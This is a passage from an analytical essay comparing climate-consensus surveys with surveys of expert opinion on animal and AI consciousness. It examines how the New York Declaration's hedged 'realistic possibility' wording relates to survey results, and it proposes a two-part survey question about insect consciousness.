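Later work has made the result much more believable. In 2021, Krista Myers, Doran and colleagues published a repeat survey, *Consensus revisited*. They invited 10,929 Earth scientists, and 2,780, about a quarter, responded. Of these, 91% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, a stronger claim than the one in the earlier survey. The researchers also used publication records to confirm who was a climate expert, and 98.7% of the 153 who qualified agreed. Both surveys had low response rates and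 could share the same bias, but agreement among specialists is so high that a modest bias would not change the conclusion. Reviews of the published literature, which do not depend on who responds to a survey, support the same conclusion.

### Using signatures to classify individual scientists

In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), William Anderegg and three colleagues used signed statements to help sort 1,372 researchers into two groups, rather than counting names to estimate how many scientists agreed. They then compared the groups' publication records. Researchers counted as "convinced by the evidence" if they had signed statements supporting the main findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or had contributed to its 2007 scientific report, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed statements rejecting those findings. Among the 200 researchers with the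 most climate publications, 2.5% were unconvinced.

The method avoids one weakness of an ordinary petition because the dissenters also had statements to sign. It still leaves out everyone who signed nothing and took no part in the IPCC's report. It also assumes that contributors to a long report accept its conclusions, which is likely but not guaranteed. Saffron O'Neill and Maxwell Boykoff objected in a published reply that labels for climate sceptics group together people with different views. Others questioned whether publication counts measure expertise, since a dominant camp may find it easier to publish, in which case the counts would partly reflect membership in the majority.

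Anderegg's figure closely matches Doran and Zimmerman's 97%, which is reassuring because the two methods have different faults. Anderegg's approach would be harder to apply to animal consciousness, because the New York Declaration has hundreds of signatories and the only traced counter-declaration has one signatory, who thinks animals are obviously sentient. A researcher such as Yoram Gutfreund, who has explained his agnosticism at length but signed neither text, would not be in either camp.

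### One question for 20,000 scientists

Vickers and colleagues designed their COVID-19 survey to test a method for measuring scientific agreement on any question. A coordinator at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed scientists there a link to one statement and the five-point scale. Answering took about ten seconds. In total, 6,807 people responded, and the response rate was unusually high for a survey of its kind.

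Researchers are less likely to ignore a short survey from a colleague than a long one from a stranger. The staff lists also provide a sampling frame. The main drawback is probably the time coordinators spend compiling the lists and sending the emails, so a project that relies on their goodwill can't run surveys too often.

Without changes, the method would poorly measure expert opinion on consciousness, because most of the scientists invited would be chemists, engineers, physicians and others who have never studied the question. If each of the 30 institutions had five consciousness researchers, the coordinators would reach 150 of them. At the COVID-19 survey's response rate, about 51 would answer, a third as many as answered at the 2025 ASSC meeting. The coordinators would need about 300 institutions to get 500 responses from consciousness researchers.

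The short format would be more useful with a better list of recipients. A learned society could send its members one statement about fish this year and one about insects the next, with a five-point scale that lets them disagree or stay neutral. Animal behaviour societies could send the same statements to their own members. This would collect less detail than a long questionnaire, but people who don't much care about consciousness would have less reason to drop out.

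The statement would also have to suit an open question. It makes sense to ask whether science has established the cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt", but if researchers were asked the same about fly consciousness, almost all of them might say no, including those who think it fairly likely. Astrobiologists have answered a better kind of question, about what is probable. In a 2024 survey published in *Nature Astronomy*, 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed that at least basic extraterrestrial life exists, and 58.2% thought that intelligent extraterrestrial life likely exists. Nobody has observed either, so experts can agree widely about what is probable without direct evidence, though their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

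### What carries over to animals and AI

The climate comparison supports surveying a defined group and reporting specialists separately, but it depends on having enough specialists and a clear result among them. When 75 of 77 people agree, adding or removing a few makes little difference. The 2025 conference survey had more than twice as many respondents who had written about consciousness (177), but they were much more evenly divided, with 86 ticking "flies" and 91 leaving it unticked.

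In climate science, agreement also rises with expertise, which suggests that people who know the evidence find it convincing. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's figures for animals show no similar pattern. Among respondents who had written about consciousness, 49% ticked "flies", compared with 47% of those who had not. For fish, the figures were 73% and 77%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and having written about consciousness is a crude measure of knowing about flies. Still, the figures give no sign that learning more about the subject leads people to one answer. On such a question, restricting a survey to "true experts" may shrink the sample without making the answer more reliable.

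Climate scientists may argue about how much warming would be catastrophic, but they agree well enough on what temperature is and how to measure it. Consciousness researchers have no comparable agreement on what "conscious" means or how to test for it.

The dispute over integrated information theory is closer to the one over animals and involves some of the same people. Birch names five present-day sceptics about animal consciousness, and four of them (Lau, LeDoux, Heyes and Carruthers) co-wrote the 2025 paper against the theory. Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who co-wrote the reply defending it, signed the New York Declaration. One possible reason is that a theory on which even simple systems can be conscious makes insect consciousness easier to accept. Klincewicz and colleagues list the welfare of insects and AI among the decisions they fear the theory could influence. Six people are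 too few to establish a pattern, but Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked all 247 of their respondents about both theories and animals. Their data could show whether people who favour integrated information theory are also more likely to tick "flies", but their paper does not include this comparison.

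## The New York Declaration's claims compared with survey answers

None of the questions in the surveys of opinion on animal consciousness repeats a claim from the New York Declaration. The best available comparison is to match each claim with the closest question and consider how the difference in wording could have changed the answers.

| What the signatories claim | Nearest survey question | Result | How the two differ |
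|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scientific support for consciousness in other mammals | Are some cats conscious? (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers) | 92% ticked the box | About belief, not evidence; cats only |
| Strong scientific support for consciousness in birds | Are most or nearly all birds conscious? (Zipple and colleagues) | 61% said yes | About belief; "conscious" meant self-aware |
| At least a realistic possibility in fish | Are some fish conscious? (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers) | 74% ticked the box | A tick meant leaning toward yes, a higher bar |
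| At least a realistic possibility in cephalopods | Are most or nearly all cephalopods conscious? (Zipple and colleagues) | 64% said yes | Higher bar; "conscious" meant self-aware |
| At least a realistic possibility in insects | Are some flies conscious? (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers) | 48% ticked the box | Higher bar; flies only |
| It is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility | Should society protect animals' welfare for their own sake? (Dreksler and colleagues) | 91% of AI researchers agreed | No mention of uncertainty; respondents were not animal specialists |
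| There is wide agreement on these points | None in these surveys | – | – |

The 74% could overestimate support for the claim, because the survey question was about some fish and the claim covers all vertebrates. It could also be an underestimate, because the question set a higher standard than the claim does.

The survey by Francken and colleagues is a better comparison for octopuses than the one in the table because it did not require self-awareness. Octopuses ranked above human babies (79.9%) in that survey. Crabs have no separate figure. The survey by Zipple and colleagues grouped them under "other invertebrates", and 52% of respondents thought at least some of those were conscious.

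### Believing in consciousness and finding the evidence strong

The declaration's phrase "strong scientific support" is a judgement about evidence. Someone who lives with a cat may find its consciousness obvious and still think scientists have little strong evidence for it. Hakwan Lau, who would like to believe that mammals and birds are probably conscious, called the findings "far from definitive" in The Transmitter. If he does lean toward that belief, he could tick the box for cats in a survey and still refuse to sign the declaration.

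Zipple and colleagues came closer to asking about evidence. In their survey, 36% of respondents said that existing techniques can measure consciousness in animals, 49% expected this to become possible, and 15% did not expect it to. Of the 100 respondents, 92 thought that most or nearly all nonhuman primates are conscious, so at least 56 held that view without saying that anyone can measure animal consciousness today. They might still accept that the support is strong, since strong evidence doesn't require a measurement. But the 92% figure doesn't measure how many respondents think the evidence is strong.

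Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked what the best guide to consciousness is in infants, who, like animals, cannot describe their experiences. Respondents could choose several answers, and 60% chose behavioural markers, the kind of evidence the declaration's organisers mostly rely on. This suggests that many researchers respect such evidence, but it does not suggest that they find it strong for any particular animal.

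The infant survey suggests how much the self-awareness definition can affect answers about birds. In that survey, 66% of respondents thought that consciousness begins at or before birth, but only 13% thought that self-consciousness does. The gap may be much smaller for birds, but the 61% probably still understates how many animal researchers think that birds have subjective experience.

### How 48 ticks can go with 83 possible signatures

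Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 48 put the probability that insects are conscious above 50%, 35 put it between 5% and 50%, and 17 put it below 5%. If researchers tick a survey's box for insects when they put the probability above 50%, and consider the possibility realistic when they put it above 5%, then 48 would tick the box and 83 could sign a statement that there is a realistic possibility that insects are conscious.

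Both figures describe the same 100 people with the same opinions, so a survey result of 48% does not refute the declaration. It does not confirm the declaration either, because it does not show the credences of the 52 people who left the box blank. All 100 researchers could sign if those 52 each had a credence of 0.3, but only the other 48 could if the 52 each had a credence of 0.01.

The number who could sign also depends on what "realistic" means. Suppose 15 of the 35 researchers in the middle have credences above 0.2 and the other 20 are below it.

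| Credence that insects are conscious | Researchers | Would tick the box | Could sign if "realistic" means above 0.05 | Could sign if it means above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Below 0.05 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 83 | 63 |

Raising the credence threshold for signing from 0.05 to 0.2 removes 20 possible signatories, although nobody's view about insects has changed. With a different split of the middle group, the total at 0.2 could range from 48 to 83. In practice, each reader of the declaration sets their own threshold, so two researchers with a credence of 0.1 can make opposite decisions about signing if they interpret "realistic" differently.

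A survey respondent can answer "no" and still agree with the declaration that consciousness is a realistic possibility. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 38% rejected consciousness in flies, but that figure includes people who only leaned toward rejecting it. Someone who thought flies had a 40% chance of being conscious could lean that way and still consider the possibility realistic.

Zipple and colleagues offer more useful evidence. Very few of their respondents were highly confident that any group of animals lacked emotions or consciousness, which fits the declaration's cautious claim about insects fairly well. But low confidence in a "no" does not show what probability a respondent would give to consciousness, and the respondents were volunteers. The team's public data would show how many people said that no insects are conscious and gave a confidence of 4 or 5. These people are the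 most likely to reject even a realistic possibility of insect consciousness.

### How paraphrases raise the bar

The organisers kept the declaration's hedge at its launch. *Announcing The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* refers to a "realistic chance of being conscious", which means much the same. Other writers used stronger words. According to The Hill, the declaration held that there was "good reason to believe" that fish, amphibians, molluscs and insects are sentient. Ten days after the launch, the campaign group Animal Ethics wrote in *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness stresses the ethical implications* (2024) of growing evidence that all vertebrates and many invertebrates are "likely conscious". Quanta Magazine's headline omitted the hedge.

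In the invented example, 83 researchers could accept "realistic possibility", but only 48 could accept "likely conscious", and presumably even fewer could accept the plain statement that insects are conscious. A reader who compared the Animal Ethics paraphrase with the survey figure for flies might blame the signatories for the paraphrase's exaggeration.

A researcher can also have practical reasons to treat an animal as conscious without being convinced that it is. Andrews has argued that treating all animals as conscious would produce the evidence that a secure theory of consciousness needs. Someone who takes animal consciousness as a working assumption for this reason could sign the declaration but leave the survey's box for flies blank.

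### Whether researchers accept the duty

Two people who both give insects a 10% chance of consciousness can disagree about whether it is irresponsible to ignore that chance.

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers did not ask about such a duty, though they would like future surveys on infants to include ethical questions and compare the answers with people's views on consciousness. In Zipple and colleagues' survey, 89% agreed that failing to consider emotions in animals risks overlooking mechanisms that humans and animals share. Someone could worry about this scientific risk without accepting any duty to the animals.

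The 91% in the table comes from Dreksler and colleagues, who asked AI researchers whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Respondents may have been thinking of dogs and cattle, whose consciousness few of them would doubt, whereas the signatories' claim is about animals whose consciousness is uncertain.

Dreksler and colleagues did ask the same researchers about uncertainty, but the question concerned AI. It asked how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before they thought it should receive at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 65%, and at least three-quarters of respondents gave 39% or more. If "realistic possibility" means a 5% or 20% chance, most of these researchers set a considerably higher threshold.

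This is the best evidence in these surveys that researchers might dispute the declaration's ethical claim, but it is indirect. People may set a higher bar for machines than for animals. The scale also had verbal labels, and 65% was labeled "moderately confident", so some respondents may have chosen the words rather than the number. A person who would not yet grant an AI system moral consideration might still think it irresponsible to ignore the question.

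The AI researchers disagreed about moral duties even when the question assumed that AI systems had subjective experience. Only 46% agreed that society should protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake, and 30% disagreed. A surveyor therefore can't use the number of researchers who attribute consciousness to a system to work out how many accept a duty towards it.

### "Wide agreement" as a claim about colleagues

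The declaration's opening refers to "wide agreement", so anyone who signs it makes a claim about her colleagues' opinions, which she knows only from what they write and say. A list of 536 signatures means that 536 people were willing to say that agreement is wide. They could all be wrong, as the AI researchers were when they guessed their colleagues' median forecast for 2034. Later signatories could also see who had already signed, which may have persuaded some of them that agreement was wide.

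Most readers will take "wide" in the statement to mean that a large share of the field agrees, and the signatures cannot establish that. If "wide" instead means that people from many specialisms agree, the launch group is good evidence for the statement, because it included experts on very different animals.

The surveys are more informative about some animals than others. When 92% of respondents tick "cats", we can reasonably say that those respondents widely agree that some cats are conscious. For insects, whether there is a consensus on a "realistic possibility" of consciousness depends on the threshold for "realistic". Francken and colleagues used a 75% rule for consensus. By that rule, the invented researchers would have a consensus if the threshold were 0.05, with 83 in favour, but not if it were 0.2, with 63 in favour.

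### The same hedge applied to AI

According to Dreksler and colleagues, some researchers already apply the declaration's reasoning to AI, arguing that a realistic possibility of subjective experience would be reason enough to consider a system's welfare. A statement modelled on the declaration might say that there is at least a realistic possibility that some current AI systems are conscious. The 6% of conference-goers who ticked "current AI systems" in 2025 are a poor basis for predicting support for such a statement, because the other 233 respondents, who left the box blank, may include people with a credence of 0.3 as well as people with a credence of zero.

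Probabilities are more informative here. Some AI researchers gave a probability for each fixed date, and the published averages and quartiles limit how many of them could have answered above a given level.

| Date by which a conscious AI system exists | Share who thought it more than 50% likely | Share who thought it at least 20% likely | Share who thought it at least 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
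| 2024 | 0–25% | 6–25% | 25–50% |
| 2034 | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
| 2100 | 50–75% | 75–100% | 75–100% |

At least a quarter of these respondents could have signed the hedged statement about AI systems in 2024 if "realistic" meant 5%, even though the median probability was 1%. The lower limit of 6% in the first row follows from the mean of 12.5%. With so many answers near zero, the mean could be that high only if some respondents gave much larger numbers.

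These ranges apply only to the people who answered. If they had held for all 9,407 researchers invited, and everyone who could sign had done so, at least 2,350 researchers would have signed a hedged declaration about the AI systems of 2024. Yet the typical researcher in the whole group would have thought it 99% likely that no such system was conscious. Journalists might well have reported the signatures as a consensus.

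Caviola and Saad also asked their hand-picked respondents for probabilities. The median probability that a digital mind would exist by 2025 was 4.5%, so at most about half of the respondents could have met a 5% threshold. However, the survey covered only minds with a roughly human capacity for welfare, so respondents had to leave out the possibility that an AI system might have faint, insect-like experiences. The survey may therefore understate how many of them saw a realistic possibility of any AI consciousness.

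The gap between the plain and the hedged wording is even larger for future AI systems. Only 39% of conference-goers ticked the box for them. At least three-quarters of the AI researchers, however, put the chance that an AI system will eventually have subjective experience at 50% or more, which is a "realistic possibility" on almost any reading. The two surveys covered different groups, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference of opinion rather than an effect of the wording.

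### A question that would test the claim about insects

To test the declaration's claim about insects directly, a surveyor could ask one question in two parts.

> Consciousness here means subjective experience. An animal is conscious if there is something it is like to be that animal.
>
> (a) Some researchers think there is at least a realistic possibility that insects are conscious. Do you agree with them, disagree, or are you undecided?
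>
> (b) How likely do you think it is that at least some insects are conscious? Give a number from 0 (certainly none are) to 1 (certainly some are), or choose "I can't give a number".

Part (a) keeps the declaration's key phrase but lets people reject it, which the signature form did not. It also separates people who are undecided from those who disagree. The last option in part (b) is for people such as Yoram Gutfreund, who thinks the question has no scientific answer and might find any number misleading.

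Comparing the two parts would show what researchers mean by "realistic". If most people with credences around 0.1 agreed with part (a), researchers would be using the word for fairly low probabilities. If people with the same credence were split on part (a), some of the apparent disagreement about insects would be about what the word means. Half the respondents should see part (b) first, because writing down a number might change how someone reads the word.

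The surveyor should ask about fish, octopuses and crabs separately, because some researchers may accept the claim for only some of these animals. If the 100 invented researchers all used a threshold of 0.05, 83 would agree and 17 would disagree in part (a). In part (b), only 48 would say that consciousness in insects is more likely than not.
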